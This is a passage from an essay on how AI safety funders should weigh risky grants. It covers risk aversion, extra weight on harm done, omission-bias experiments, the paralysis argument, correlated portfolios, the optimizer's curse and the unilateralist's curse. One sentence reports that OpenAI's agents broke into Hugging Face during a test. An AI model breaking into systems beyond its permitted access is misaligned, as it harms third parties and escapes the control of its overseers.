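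Kowalczyk and Venkatesh found another odd result, which affects the case for keeping options open. Suppose all civilizations have a 70% chance of becoming utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance of becoming dystopias, worth −100, and humanity must decide whether to end itself now or later. Waiting gives it a 50% chance of being able to reach a second planet and prevent a civilization from arising there. With r(p) = p², ending civilization on Earth now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, although preventing the second civilization would score better than letting it develop. Waiting scores worse because it adds a middle outcome, in which no second civilization arises, and this reduces the weight on the best case more than the weight on the worst. An agent who follows Buchak's theory can therefore turn down a useful option that requires no sacrifice, and might in principle turn down a free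 pilot study.

### How the ranking of causes changes

In 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities calculated how several kinds of risk aversion would change the ranking of charitable causes. It used models of real and hypothetical projects, and measured good in years of healthy human life or their equivalent for animals. The table shows some of its results as scores per $1,000 spent, converted from powers of ten into ordinary numbers. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing.

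| Project | Expected value | Risk averse about own effect | Risk averse about the world | Same, with strong aversion to unknown probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, risky project | 100,000 | −200,000 | 20,000 | −16,000 |
| Existential risk, conservative project | 40,000 | −6,300 | 7,900 | 4,000 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 1,300 | 630 | 1,300 | 630 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 20 | 16 | 20 | 16 |

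The units differ between columns, so only the order within a column means much. The two existential risk projects rank highest on expected value and still rank above the others for someone who is moderately risk averse about the world. For someone moderately risk averse about their own effect, both score below zero and the hen project ranks first. A score can be negative only if a project might do harm, so these results depend on the modeled chance that work on existential risk backfires.

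The results also depend on how long a success lasts. In the table, the effects of the two existential risk projects last 10,000 to 100,000 years. If they last only 100 to 1,000 years, the risky project's expected value falls to about 1,600, close to that of the hen project, and its score under risk aversion about the world falls to about 200. Neither existential risk project is specifically about AI, and the inputs are rough. The calculations are better evidence that the two kinds of risk aversion conflict than that any particular project deserves funding.

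### What a very uncertain world does to risk aversion

Rethink Priorities described the world with only eight states, which combine whether hens suffer immensely, whether shrimp do, and whether the future is lost. Real uncertainty about how much good and bad there is in the world is far wider. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) shows that, with enough of this background uncertainty, an option with a higher expected value can become stochastically dominant even if it was not dominant when considered alone. Anyone who respects stochastic dominance must then choose it, however much they dislike risk.

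The bold grant illustrates why. Suppose the value of everything else in the world is independent of the grant and follows a double exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak and fatter tails than a bell curve. The first column below gives that value's average distance from the center of the distribution. The other columns show how much each grant would add to the risk-weighted score of the whole world if r(p) = p².

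| Background uncertainty | Safe grant adds | Bold grant adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | −4.1 |
| 10 | 0.9 | −1.4 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 6.8 |

With no background uncertainty, the grant is the only thing that can go wrong, and the results are the same as for a funder who looks only at the difference made. As the uncertainty grows, the grant's failures make up less and less of what could go wrong in the world, and the scores approach the grants' expected values. At 100 units of uncertainty, the bold grant is more likely than the safe one to bring the world to any given total, so it stochastically dominates the safe one. One successful bold grant would achieve 100 units, and most people are far more uncertain than that about the state of the world.

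Tarsney acknowledges in *Exceeding Expectations* that the effect is much weaker when a tiny probability decides which option has the higher expected value. For example, one option might produce one unit of good for certain, while another has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing 10 billion units, for an expected value of 10. With the same kind of distribution, the background uncertainty would have to be about a billion units before the second option became dominant. Tarsney thinks people are probably uncertain enough that even those who distrust tiny probabilities should put existential risk first when expected value favors it. But he considers this a borderline case, and says other reasonable estimates could reverse the conclusion.

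If the background uncertainty followed a bell curve, the bold grant would never quite be dominant, because its possible harm would make the worst totals more likely. The argument also requires the background to be largely independent of the project, which is doubtful for much AI safety work. Such work may be most likely to backfire in worlds that are already going badly, for instance because the leading companies are reckless. If so, the grant's failures add to the worst outcomes instead of being spread across all outcomes, and a cautious funder has more reason to refuse it.

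None of this persuades someone who is risk averse about their own effect, because that person leaves the rest of the world out of the calculation. But Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2023), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, proved that, with plausible amounts of background risk, no theory of choice can take that risk into account, respect stochastic dominance, and be risk averse over small gambles. Most grants are small gambles compared with everything else that could happen. A funder who always refuses such grants because of the spread of their possible outcomes must therefore either disregard the rest of the world or sometimes choose an option that gives the world worse prospects.

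## Whether harm done counts for more than good forgone

A funder who is not averse to risk can still refuse the bold grant because they think causing harm is worse than failing to do good. This view is about how much harm matters, so it applies even when the outcome is certain. A simple way to express it is to multiply each unit of harm by a weight w and leave the units of good unchanged. The bold grant then scores 10 − 3w and the safe grant 0.95 − 0.05w.

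| Weight on harm | Safe grant | Bold grant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | −2 |
| 10 | 0.45 | −20 |

The safe grant becomes the better choice when harm is given about 3.1 times the weight of good. A funder who gives harm twice the weight should still choose the bold grant, but one who gives it ten times the weight should not. Psychologists have measured something close to this weight.

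### The vaccination experiments

In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked 53 undergraduates to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent every case, but its side effects would kill some children, not necessarily those the disease would have killed. The students gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they thought the government should still require vaccination. Any rate below 10 saves lives overall, so someone who counts all deaths equally should accept 9. Only 9% of the students accepted a rate that high, while 57% chose a figure between 1 and 8, and 23% would not accept a single death.

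The answers changed when the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway, and 47% then accepted a rate of 9. Making the vaccine five times as expensive had no effect. The students apparently objected to killing children who would otherwise have lived, even to save a larger number. Ritov and Baron call this omission bias, a tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing to equal or smaller harm from acting. Some students who explained their reluctance said they would feel more responsible if the vaccine killed their child than if the disease did.

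In a second experiment, the average student would vaccinate their own imaginary child if the vaccine killed no more than about 5.5 in 10,000 children, which implies a weight of a little under 2. A later experiment instead told students how many children the vaccine would kill and asked how many the flu would have to kill before they would vaccinate. The average answers imply weights from about 11 to more than 250. A few very high answers can inflate such an average, and people's moral views don't change that much between questionnaires. The experiments are much better evidence that some people put extra weight on harm they cause than of how much extra weight they put on it.

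The students also became more cautious when told that a hidden group of children was especially vulnerable to the vaccine, although the overall death rate was the same and no test could identify the group. The average acceptable rate fell from 5.5 to 4.4, and to 3.2 when the description included a chemical in the body that made the vaccine dangerous. A hidden group vulnerable to the flu had no clear effect. Similarly, a grant reviewer who lists the ways a project might backfire, but not the harm that might occur without it, could turn against the project without having learned anything about its odds, although such lists often do contain new information.

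### How well the finding has held up

Connolly and Reb (2003) argued in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision* that the earlier questions had made people look more opposed to vaccination than they were. When they gave 103 students and 192 other adults a case in which the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced, a clear majority of each group chose to vaccinate. People seemed to choose whichever option they expected to regret less, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse.

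Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, answered with new data in which the bias appeared again, though some people showed the opposite bias, toward action. They concluded that people mostly object to causing harm *directly*, rather than to acting in itself. They also argued that the bias matters even if only a substantial minority has it, which is fair for a vaccination programme because it needs nearly everyone to take part. In grantmaking, a cautious minority matters less if an applicant can go to another funder, and more if every committee member has a veto.

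Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) later tested the bias outside vaccination. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, they recruited 313 participants to repeat a classic study. In one story, a tennis player either recommends a salad dressing that will make his opponent ill or says nothing while the opponent orders it. Participants judged recommending the dressing worse than staying silent by a little under half a standard deviation, a moderate difference.

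*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples and found a similar average effect, 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.77) and some sign that journals had favored positive results. The effect was stronger when people blamed others for harmful actions than when they made their own decisions, but it could still influence a funder who expects to be blamed.

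None of these participants was a professional grantmaker, which may matter. Ritov and Baron mention earlier work in which people in positions of responsibility showed the opposite bias and preferred to act.

Institutions can penalize harmful action more than harmful inaction, whatever their staff feel. Ritov and Baron point out that American courts held manufacturers liable for injuries from the vaccines they sold, but not for choosing not to make a vaccine. In 1987, the only American maker of a combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus was setting aside 70% of the price to cover claims. The maker of one polio vaccine had to pay when it occasionally caused polio, while nobody sued the maker of a rival vaccine that sometimes failed to prevent the disease. Funders are in a similar position. If a grant does visible damage, journalists and lawyers can identify who funded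 it, but if a funder turns down a project that would have worked, probably nobody ever finds out.

### Risk as an excuse

Some caution about good causes may have nothing to do with harm. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) had 100 students choose between payments to themselves and payments to the American Red Cross. She first found the donation each student valued as much as $10 for themselves. Forty-two would not give up the $10 even for a $30 donation, so her main results cover 57 others, for whom the equivalent donation averaged $17.30. Exley then replaced the certain payments with lotteries that might pay nothing and measured how much less the students valued the lotteries.

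Students treated risk in whichever way let them keep the money. When the alternative to a charity lottery was a certain donation, so that the charity got the money either way, a 5% chance of the lottery paying nothing reduced its value to students by 8%. When the alternative was cash for the student, the same chance reduced it by 32%. When students had to choose between themselves and the charity, a 50% chance of paying nothing reduced the value of the charity's lottery by about 60%, but that of their own by only about 40%.

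Exley's lotteries could fail but could not hurt anyone, and a foundation's staff cannot keep the money they decline to spend. Her results therefore apply more directly to a private donor who cites uncertainty as a reason to give nothing, or to a researcher who cites it as a reason to stay in a comfortable job. But a program officer has a reputation to protect, and refusing a difficult application saves a lot of work. Exley's method suggests comparing a funder's reactions to grants that carry the same risk. If they object to a 5% risk only when the grant could embarrass them, the objection is probably not about the risk to the world.

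### What is known about AI safety funders

Karnofsky's 2016 policy of accepting a more than 90% chance of failure shows that a large funder was willing, at least in principle, to waste money. It is much weaker evidence about the funder's willingness to cause harm.

After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports alignment research among other things, wrote in a personal capacity that donating to the fund was not definitely net positive. The grantmaker doubted that any action meant to improve the long-term future could have more than about a 60% or 70% chance of doing so, and warned readers not to rely on the exact figures. If the fund holds roughly the same view, it cannot be refusing everything with more than a 10% chance of net harm, because it would have nothing left to support.

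The same grantmaker recalled a few grants they had liked but that the fund could not make for legal or public-relations reasons. For the most promising ones, someone at the fund tried to introduce the applicants to other funders. This is evidence of a limited kind of caution, because there were few such grants, the obstacle was not expected harm to the world, and some of the projects may have found money elsewhere. The fund had also not tracked its harmful grants well enough for the grantmaker to name the ten worst, so nobody could tell whether it had been too cautious or not cautious enough.

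Spending totals don't show whether funders neglect bold projects either, because they include only what grantmakers chose to fund. To show that funders do, someone would have to compare accepted and rejected applications, with the reviewers' estimates of benefit and harm, and then follow the rejected projects that went ahead anyway. Neither the people who say AI safety neglects bold work nor those who say the field is reckless have done anything like this, and both rely on anecdote.

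### Doing harm and allowing it

Some funders may put extra weight on the harm they cause. Whether that is a mistake is a moral question, and many philosophers would defend them. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh, 2023) describes the common view that, other things being equal, the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against merely allowing it.

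In a well-known example from the philosopher Philippa Foot, you are driving to save five people from the tide, and the only route that will get you there in time is a narrow path with someone walking on it. Most people think you must not run over the walker, even though the five will drown if you stop.

The difference between doing and allowing cannot explain this judgement by itself, because driving on would also actively *save* five people. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) follow the philosopher Shelly Kagan in adding the principle that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them by the same amount. The weight w represents this principle. The bold grant might harm some people and might help others, and the funder has to decide how to compare the harm with the benefit.

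Ritov and Baron think it is usually a mistake to give harm done more weight than good forgone. They agree that harmful actions tend to deserve more blame than harmful omissions, since people who act usually know more, try harder and have worse intentions. But these differences disappear when one person knowingly compares both options. Suppose you can either kill five people or let ten die, all drawn at random from a population of 1,000. Each person has a 0.5% chance of dying if you act and a 1% chance if you don't, so everyone would want you to act.

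That is a good argument when everyone shares the risk and the benefit, but it does not work for Foot's driver, because the walker gains nothing from the rescue and would object.

### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that extra weight on doing harm has an absurd consequence if it covers everything a person causes. The reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. Almost anything you do will eventually cause many deaths and prevent many others, in ways you cannot foresee.
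2. If you act, you *do* those harms. If you sit still, you merely *allow* whatever harms occur.
3. You have no reason to expect more unforeseeable harm from acting than from sitting still.
4. Doing harm is worse than allowing it, but doing good is not correspondingly better than allowing it.
5. When outcomes are uncertain, you should weigh your reasons by their probabilities.
6. So you should try to do as little as possible.

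The first step relies on how easily small changes affect who is born. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day, and a few milliseconds can decide which sperm fertilizes the egg. Any drive might change who is born in this way, though not every drive does. The different child then grows up and affects other people's timing in turn. The average American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about 3 in 1,000 accidents are fatal, so over the centuries such a drive leads to many deaths and prevents many others.

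The fourth step needs its second half, because otherwise the good you do would gain as much extra weight as the harm you do. MacAskill and Mogensen defend it with a case in which you can use a vial of medicine to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five. If doing good counted for more than allowing good, to the same degree that doing harm counts for more than allowing harm, it seems you should save the one yourself, which is clearly wrong.

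Suppose that either course leads to 100 unforeseeable deaths and 100 unforeseeable rescues, and that deaths you cause have a weight of 2 while everything else has a weight of 1. Staying at home scores −100 + 100 = 0, and driving scores −200 + 100 = −100. The value of the milk is too small to make up the difference, and so are the 0.9 units expected from the safe grant, which changes who is born just as the drive does. Writing to the applicant to turn the grant down also changes who is born.

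MacAskill and Mogensen think the conclusion that people should sit still shows that something is wrong with the usual combination of moral principles. They do not recommend acting on it.

### Ways out

One reply is that unforeseeable effects do not count morally. Another is that you are not responsible for what results from someone else's free choice, so the driver who crashes in 2090 caused the death, not you. MacAskill and Mogensen reject both replies. The second would also excuse far too much in AI safety, where most of the feared harms depend on other people's decisions. A researcher who publishes a technique that will obviously make a dangerous model easier to sell bears some responsibility, even though a company decides to sell it.

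*Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* suggests a narrower version of this idea, in which you cause an outcome, for moral purposes, only if your action makes it more likely than the alternatives would. In this sense, your mother's marriage to your father caused your birth, but her schoolteacher did not, even though you would not exist without that teacher. Likewise, people may blame an arms dealer for a murder, but not everyone in the supply chains that made the murder possible.

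This answers the example of the trip to the supermarket without excusing every harm that comes about through other people's actions. A funder still has to count any harm that a grant foreseeably makes more likely, such as a faster race between AI companies. But it can ignore the effects of merely changing who meets whom, because refusing the grant would have equally unpredictable effects.

A third reply is that an action is justified if it makes nobody's prospects worse at the time it is taken, even if some people end up harmed. This resembles Ritov and Baron's argument about the ten deaths, and it suits harms spread over a whole population. It is harder to apply to people who will exist only because of the action, since they had no earlier prospects to compare. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this reply too.

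They prefer the reply that the argument leaves out actions *aimed* at improving the very long-term future. If such an action does enough good, it can outweigh the penalty on unforeseeable harm. In the illustration, a project would have to do more than 100 units of expected good to be better than staying at home. The drawback is a very demanding morality, which would require people to spend much of their lives on such projects.

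On those premises, no project is harmless if unforeseeable effects count, so a strict aversion to causing harm permits only projects that do an enormous amount of good. It therefore rules out projects that are merely not net-negative, even though it seems like the natural basis for preferring them. Someone who wants to defend modest, careful work has to limit the aversion to a narrower class of harms.

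### A constraint without a general penalty

One natural limit is to rule out wronging particular people, for instance by defrauding investors, deceiving a legislator or attacking somebody. A funder can reject every project that depends on such methods, however good its expected results, and then compare the expected good and harm of the rest at their ordinary value, with w equal to 1.

Suppose the bold grant's 10 units of harm come from slightly speeding up AI. Everyone shares that risk and would share the benefit if the project succeeded, so Ritov and Baron's argument applies and the grant's value is 7. Now suppose the project had the same chances and expected value but depended on winning a vote by lying to legislators about a test result. The funder should refuse it, even if the chance of failure were zero.

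A person can hold either of these attitudes without the other, because the constraint depends on how a project treats people and the penalty depends on how much harm might follow. Someone who holds only the constraint would fund the version that might speed up AI and refuse the one that relies on lying. Someone who holds only a penalty with a weight of 4 would refuse both, but might approve a smaller lie that was very unlikely to go wrong.

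Practical reasons for caution do not require a general penalty for causing harm either. People tend to overrate their own projects, and a scandal can damage a whole field, but a funder should account for these problems by raising the estimate of harm or lowering the estimate of benefit. A funder who then also doubles the harm because "we would have caused it" counts the same worry twice.

The Long-Term Future Fund's refusals mix these considerations. A law against fraud protects people whom the constraint is meant to protect, so a refusal on legal grounds may be what the constraint requires. Bad publicity may harm the field, or it may just be unpleasant for the funder.

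The harder cases involve risks to identifiable people whom nobody means to harm. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into during a test, is more like the walker on the path than someone in the population of 1,000. A funder could reasonably insist on secure containment for such a test, even if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm, and still support an alignment paper that might make powerful AI arrive an hour sooner.

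## One project, many projects and many decision-makers

A funder who has decided how much weight to give harm still has to estimate how likely it is. Several people in the field have published or stated estimates, and most are near even odds. Those odds are less worrying for a funder who backs a hundred projects than for one who backs a single project, as long as the hundred wouldn't all fail together. But when several funders judge the same project separately, the one who makes the biggest mistake may decide what happens to it.

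### The odds people give

The Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker doubted that any action could have much more than a 60% or 70% chance of improving the long-term future, because each project rests on a long chain of assumptions. Persuading a particular senator to back a limit on the size of AI models, for instance, does good only if the senator's support matters, the limit becomes law and the law makes AI safer. The odds improve for someone who expects AI to threaten human extinction soon, because it is easier to tell whether an action lowers that risk than whether it improves the far future. The grantmaker thought that a donor willing to give up more than 99.9% of the expected benefit could find somewhat more reliable projects, but that even this would be hard.

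Karnofsky is more pessimistic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, Wiblin suggested that work on alignment, interpretability or security was about 60% likely to look good in 20 to 50 years if it made any difference, though he expected that most of it would make none. Wiblin found 51% more realistic over billions of years. Karnofsky thought the truth was "worse than 51/49", because people overrate how reliably good their actions are and each new consideration brings the odds closer to even. He allowed that 60/40 might be reasonable for less ambitious work. But most people go into AI hoping to affect the very long-term future, and he suggested global poverty or farm animal welfare for anyone who wants to do modest, dependable good. He still considers AI safety a great cause to work in.

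A writer who in June 2026 listed ways that safety work can backfire put the chance that AI safety has been net positive so far at "maybe 60%", and added that the figure could easily change.

| Who | What the odds are about | Chance of net good |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker | one action, judged by the long-term future | at most about 60–70% |
| Wiblin | some kinds of safety work, judged after 20–50 years, if they have any effect | about 60% |
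| Karnofsky | AI work, judged by the very long-term future | barely above 50% |
| Author of the 2026 list | the whole field so far | maybe 60% |

These are all impressions, given in answer to different questions. The gap between 51% and 60% also matters more than it seems. If a project would do as much good if it went well as harm if it went badly, its expected value would be 2% of that amount at 51/49 and 20% at 60/40, ten times as much. If the good and the harm differ in size, as they do for the bold grant, the odds alone are a poor guide to expected value.

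Someone in the discussion with the grantmaker was surprised by the low figures because they had assumed that most people doing this kind of work were nearly certain it was net positive. Another doubted that, and suggested that people are confident that their work has positive expected value, not that it will turn out well. A researcher can think their work is good in expectation while admitting a 40% chance that it will do harm.

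One commenter on Open Philanthropy's new requests for proposals was not confident that the requests were net positive, but was about as confident as they ever were about a question of AI strategy, which shows how low the usual standard of confidence is. The commenter also saw about a 50% chance that the organizer had something better to do.

### What experts disagree about

In late 2022, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked 229 people who knew the subject how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals, and 107 replied. Each goal was narrower than "reduce the risk of accidents" but broader than a particular project. The organization left the results out of the published post and put them in a shared folder, with conditions on passing them on. One of the people behind the survey later noted that it came before ChatGPT, which opened several policy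 opportunities, so the answers are a poor guide to what the same experts would think now.

Two other surveys suggest that experts disagree more about the pace of AI than about precautions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) found that researchers were divided on whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that research to reduce AI's risks should get more priority. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, found overwhelming support among 51 experts for measures such as assessing risks before releasing a system, testing it for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders audit it.

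But people can agree that a practice is good without agreeing that a particular grant to promote it would help. The grant might pay for a weak version of the practice, or annoy the people who have to adopt it. And if nearly everyone supports a measure, companies might have adopted it without the grant.

### A hundred coin flips

The grantmaker responded to poor odds by considering many actions together. In this model, each action is the flip of a coin slightly biased towards heads, with heads worth +1 and tails −1. A grantmaker may look into more than a hundred grants a year, and the total of many independent flips will probably be positive.

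The number of flips needed depends on the coin's bias. With a 60% coin, a single flip does harm 40% of the time, but the total of 100 flips is negative only about 1.7% of the time. With a 51% coin, the total of 100 flips is negative 38% of the time, and it takes about 10,000 flips to bring that down to 2%. The 51% coin needs a hundred times as many flips because its advantage is a tenth as large. If Karnofsky is right about the odds, few people will make enough independent decisions to be confident that their work as a whole has helped.

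The bold grant behaves less simply, because its successes are rare and large. The following table assumes that the grants succeed or fail independently.

| Number of bold grants | Expected total | Chance that the total is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 30% |
| 4 | 28 | 53% |
| 10 | 70 | 34% |
| 20 | 140 | 13% |
| 100 | 700 | 0.6% |

A funder who makes a few bold grants is more likely to do net harm than one who makes a single bold grant. With four grants, there is a 66% chance that none succeeds, in which case a single harmful failure makes the total negative. With a hundred grants, the funder can expect about ten successes and thirty harmful failures, and the successes nearly always outweigh the failures. Each grant has the same expected value for a foundation making a hundred grants as for a donor making four, but only the foundation can rely on having enough successes.

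The grantmaker suggested that people with few flips should think of themselves as part of a group, much as voters do. One vote almost never matters, but people who think alike can elect a good leader together. In the same way, if enough people take on research projects that will probably fail but are slightly positive in expectation, some should succeed.

In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, Wilkinson (2022) argues more formally for a similar conclusion, that evidential decision theory implies risk neutrality in moral choices, given plausible assumptions about the world. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by what you should expect to be true if you take them. If many people reason as you do, your decision to take a gamble is evidence that they will take similar gambles. You should then expect the result of many gambles instead of one, and if those gambles are independent, their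 average will be close to the expected value. Someone who counts only what their own action causes can reject this argument, since their choice does not make anyone else choose the same way.

Independence is not always enough, because one very bad flip can outweigh all the others. Suppose each bold grant has an extra 1-in-1,000 chance of doing 5,000 units of harm, replacing some of the cases where it would have changed nothing. This lowers its expected value from 7 to 2, which is more than the safe grant's 0.9. But a hundred such grants have about a 10% chance of including at least one disaster, and the rest would almost never make up for it. The grantmaker thought it fairly likely, though not certain, that one or a few flips account for most of the total in real life.

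### When every bet relies on the same idea

The grantmaker also thought the flips were highly, though not perfectly, correlated. For example, someone may support training programs, conferences and fellowships for different reasons that all assume more people in the field means more safety. If newcomers mostly advance AI capabilities instead, all of those projects do harm.

Suppose a hundred bold grants share an assumption that has a 15% chance of being false, and every grant does 10 units of harm if it is. If the assumption is true, the grants behave as before. Each one is then worth

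0.85 × 7 + 0.15 × (−10) = 4.45

The hundred grants are net harmful about 15.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they were independent. Even with a million grants, the figure could not fall below 15%. The number of grants in a portfolio is therefore a poor measure of how diversified it is.

A funder who cares only about expected value should still prefer these grants to safe ones, since 4.45 is more than 0.9. The chance that the shared assumption is wrong lowers the expected value of each grant, but the fact that all the grants would fail together doesn't lower it further. This correlation matters to someone who is risk averse about the world or thinks the field would struggle to recover from a large setback.

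Suppose the grants are divided between two assumptions, with fifty relying on each, and each assumption independently has a 15% chance of being false. The chance that the total is negative rises from 15% to about 22%, because one false assumption is often enough to wipe out the gains from the other fifty grants. But the chance of losing the full 1,000 units falls from 15% to about 2%. If each possible net loss is multiplied by its probability, the sum falls from about 150 units to 70. A funder who tried only to minimize the chance of net harm would put all the grants on one assumption, even though that more than doubles this probability-weighted loss.

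*Playing in the dark*, a June 2026 essay, recommends a diversified portfolio for a different reason. It estimates that a strong professional poker player's advantage over a competent player is around 5% of the money wagered, and that luck outweighs this advantage for roughly the first hundred thousand hands. Humanity will go through the arrival of powerful AI only once, so apparent success is weak evidence of skill. Yet people in the field tend to rush toward the same thing after a surprise, because they share a model of the risk that nobody can check. The essay advises them to spread their bets, as startup investors do, and to include some that look unpromising.

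The advice to spread bets is sound if the shared model might be wrong. But the essay goes too far in claiming that ideas the field finds unpromising are systematically undervalued because the future will be surprising. If nobody can predict well, the favored ideas are probably worse than they look and the disfavored ones better, which narrows the gap but doesn't put the disfavored ideas ahead. A better reason for a funder to support an unusual project is that it would still work if the common assumption were false.

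### A crowd of risk-neutral altruists

The same question came up in an online exchange about maximizing expected value. The original poster described an action with ten equally likely outcomes. Six do 1 unit of harm, three change nothing and one does 7 units of good. The action's expected value is 0.1, so someone who looks only at expected value would take it, even though it does harm 60% of the time. The poster found this disturbing and thought a lot of AI safety research might be similar, with a high chance of advancing capabilities a little and a small chance of greatly reducing the risk.

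Someone answered that what looks reckless for one person can be sensible for a crowd. If a thousand altruists each take an independent risk, the successes make up for the failures, just as an index fund does well although some of its companies go bankrupt. They made exceptions for very large actors, whose failures nobody else can offset, and for people who share mistaken beliefs.

The answer used a poor example. It compared an option with no chance of harm and an expected value of 9.9999 to one with a 20% chance of harm and an expected value of 10, and claimed that a thousand people who chose the risky option would do far more good. On those figures, they would do an average of 0.1 units more in total. The argument works much better for the two grants. A hundred bold grants have a total expected value of 700 units, compared with 90 for a hundred safe ones, and the bold grants do more good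 in total about 98% of the time.

It works less well for the action with ten outcomes, because its expected value is so small relative to its spread. If a hundred people took that action independently, the total would be negative about a third of the time, and with a thousand it would still be negative about 9% of the time. The person who started the exchange raised the same problem, noting that many communities are small and many kinds of project get only a few attempts.

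Another participant doubted that the projects are independent, since many of them depend on approval from a few funders and grew out of the same ideas. This is probably the most serious objection for AI safety. Two alignment teams may succeed or fail independently at their research, but if both rely on AI companies adopting what they invent, they share the risk that the companies won't.

Somebody else accepted risk-neutral choices in theory but not in practice, because estimates of the value of long shots tend to be too high. The reply was that people should correct the estimates and keep maximizing expected value. There is a standard way to make that correction.

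### Why the best-looking project disappoints

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when somebody estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average. This happens because an option is more likely to come first if its estimate is too high.

*Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their simplest example. Three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, so anyone who takes it at face value should expect to be disappointed by that amount. More options and larger errors increase the expected disappointment. If a funder reviewed a hundred worthless applications and the errors had a standard deviation of 10,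 the funder would, on average, think the best one was worth about 25.

Smith and Winkler (2007) later issued a correction because a mistake in their simulation had made some of their figures wrong. The general pattern remained, including the finding that disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. If one project is much better than the rest, luck accounts for less of its lead.

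*The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the chosen option may still be the best one available, even though the estimate of what it will deliver is inflated. In the example with three worthless options, no other choice would have been better. But a comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* points out that people can predictably choose the wrong option when some estimates are much less reliable than others. The commenter worried about comparing AI safety research, whose value is very uncertain, with cash payments to poor people, whose short-term benefits are much better understood. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal raises the curse as a problem for anyone who ranks charities by their estimated effect.

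The usual remedy is to combine each estimate with what the funder knew about similar projects beforehand. Suppose the true values of such projects follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and the estimate x has an error with standard deviation e. The corrected estimate is

m + (x − m) × s² ÷ (s² + e²)

The less reliable an estimate is, the closer the correction moves it to the average of similar projects. Suppose that average is −1, with a standard deviation of 5. If the bold grant's estimate of 7 has an error of 10, its corrected value is −1 + 8 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the safe grant's estimate of 0.9 has an error of 1, its corrected value is 0.83. The safe grant is now slightly better, although the bold grant's original estimate was almost eight times as high.

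That result depends heavily on what the funder believed beforehand.

| Average value of similar projects | Standard deviation | Bold grant, corrected | Safe grant, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 5 | 1.4 | 0.87 |
| −1 | 10 | 3.0 | 0.88 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.7 | 0.52 |

If similar projects are worth zero on average instead of −1, the bold grant is again the better choice. It is also better if projects differ more from one another, since a high estimate is then more believable. The case for hits assumes that a few projects are enormously valuable, so someone who accepts it should not use a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, which makes a value of 100 practically impossible. People who disagree about how often huge successes occur will correct the same estimate by different amounts, so the correction can't settle the argument about bold grants by itself.

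A funder can also correct too much. If the bold grant's 10% chance of success comes from the record of similar projects, the estimate of 7 already includes the skepticism that the formula is meant to add. The curse also affects estimates of harm, so a funder who rejects the ten projects with the worst estimates has probably overestimated the harm from those ten. But a heavy correction is reasonable for applications to fund ambitious work, where large, poorly founded claims of benefit are common.

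### When one funder is enough

When several funders consider a harmful project, one of them may fund it even if each is careful. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want to do good and any of whom could take some action alone. The more people who consider a harmful action, the greater the chance that one of them misjudges it badly enough to go ahead.

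In their model, each of N people estimates an action's true value V with an independent random error. If V is negative, the probability that at least one person mistakenly thinks it is positive is

1 − F(−V)^N

where F(−V) is the probability that one person's error is too small to make the action look good. Suppose a project is worth −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single funder would approve it 16% of the time. With five funders, each of whom can pay for it alone, at least one approves it 58% of the time, and with ten, 82%. None of them needs to be selfish or biased toward action for this to happen.

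One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, who in 1859 had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia and thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but one was enough to cause a plague. The unilateralist's curse is most serious when nobody can undo the action. When someone can undo it, the curse still wastes resources and may start a damaging struggle between people who disagree.

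The same mathematics applies in reverse when anyone can block an action. If a project worth +1 needs the approval of all five funders, and each approves it 84% of the time, all five approve it only 42% of the time. Bostrom and his co-authors compare this to the veto in the United Nations Security Council, where any one of the five permanent members can block a resolution the other four support.

In AI safety, a researcher who finds a dangerous method can publish it without anyone's permission, and a funder can pay for a small project that others have rejected. The Long-Term Future Fund introduces some applicants to other funders, which can give a second chance to good projects, but also to bad ones. But a new laboratory that needs several large donors may depend on each of them. Adding funders can therefore make the field more reckless when a project needs only one of them, or more timid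 when it needs all of them.

### Rules for a group

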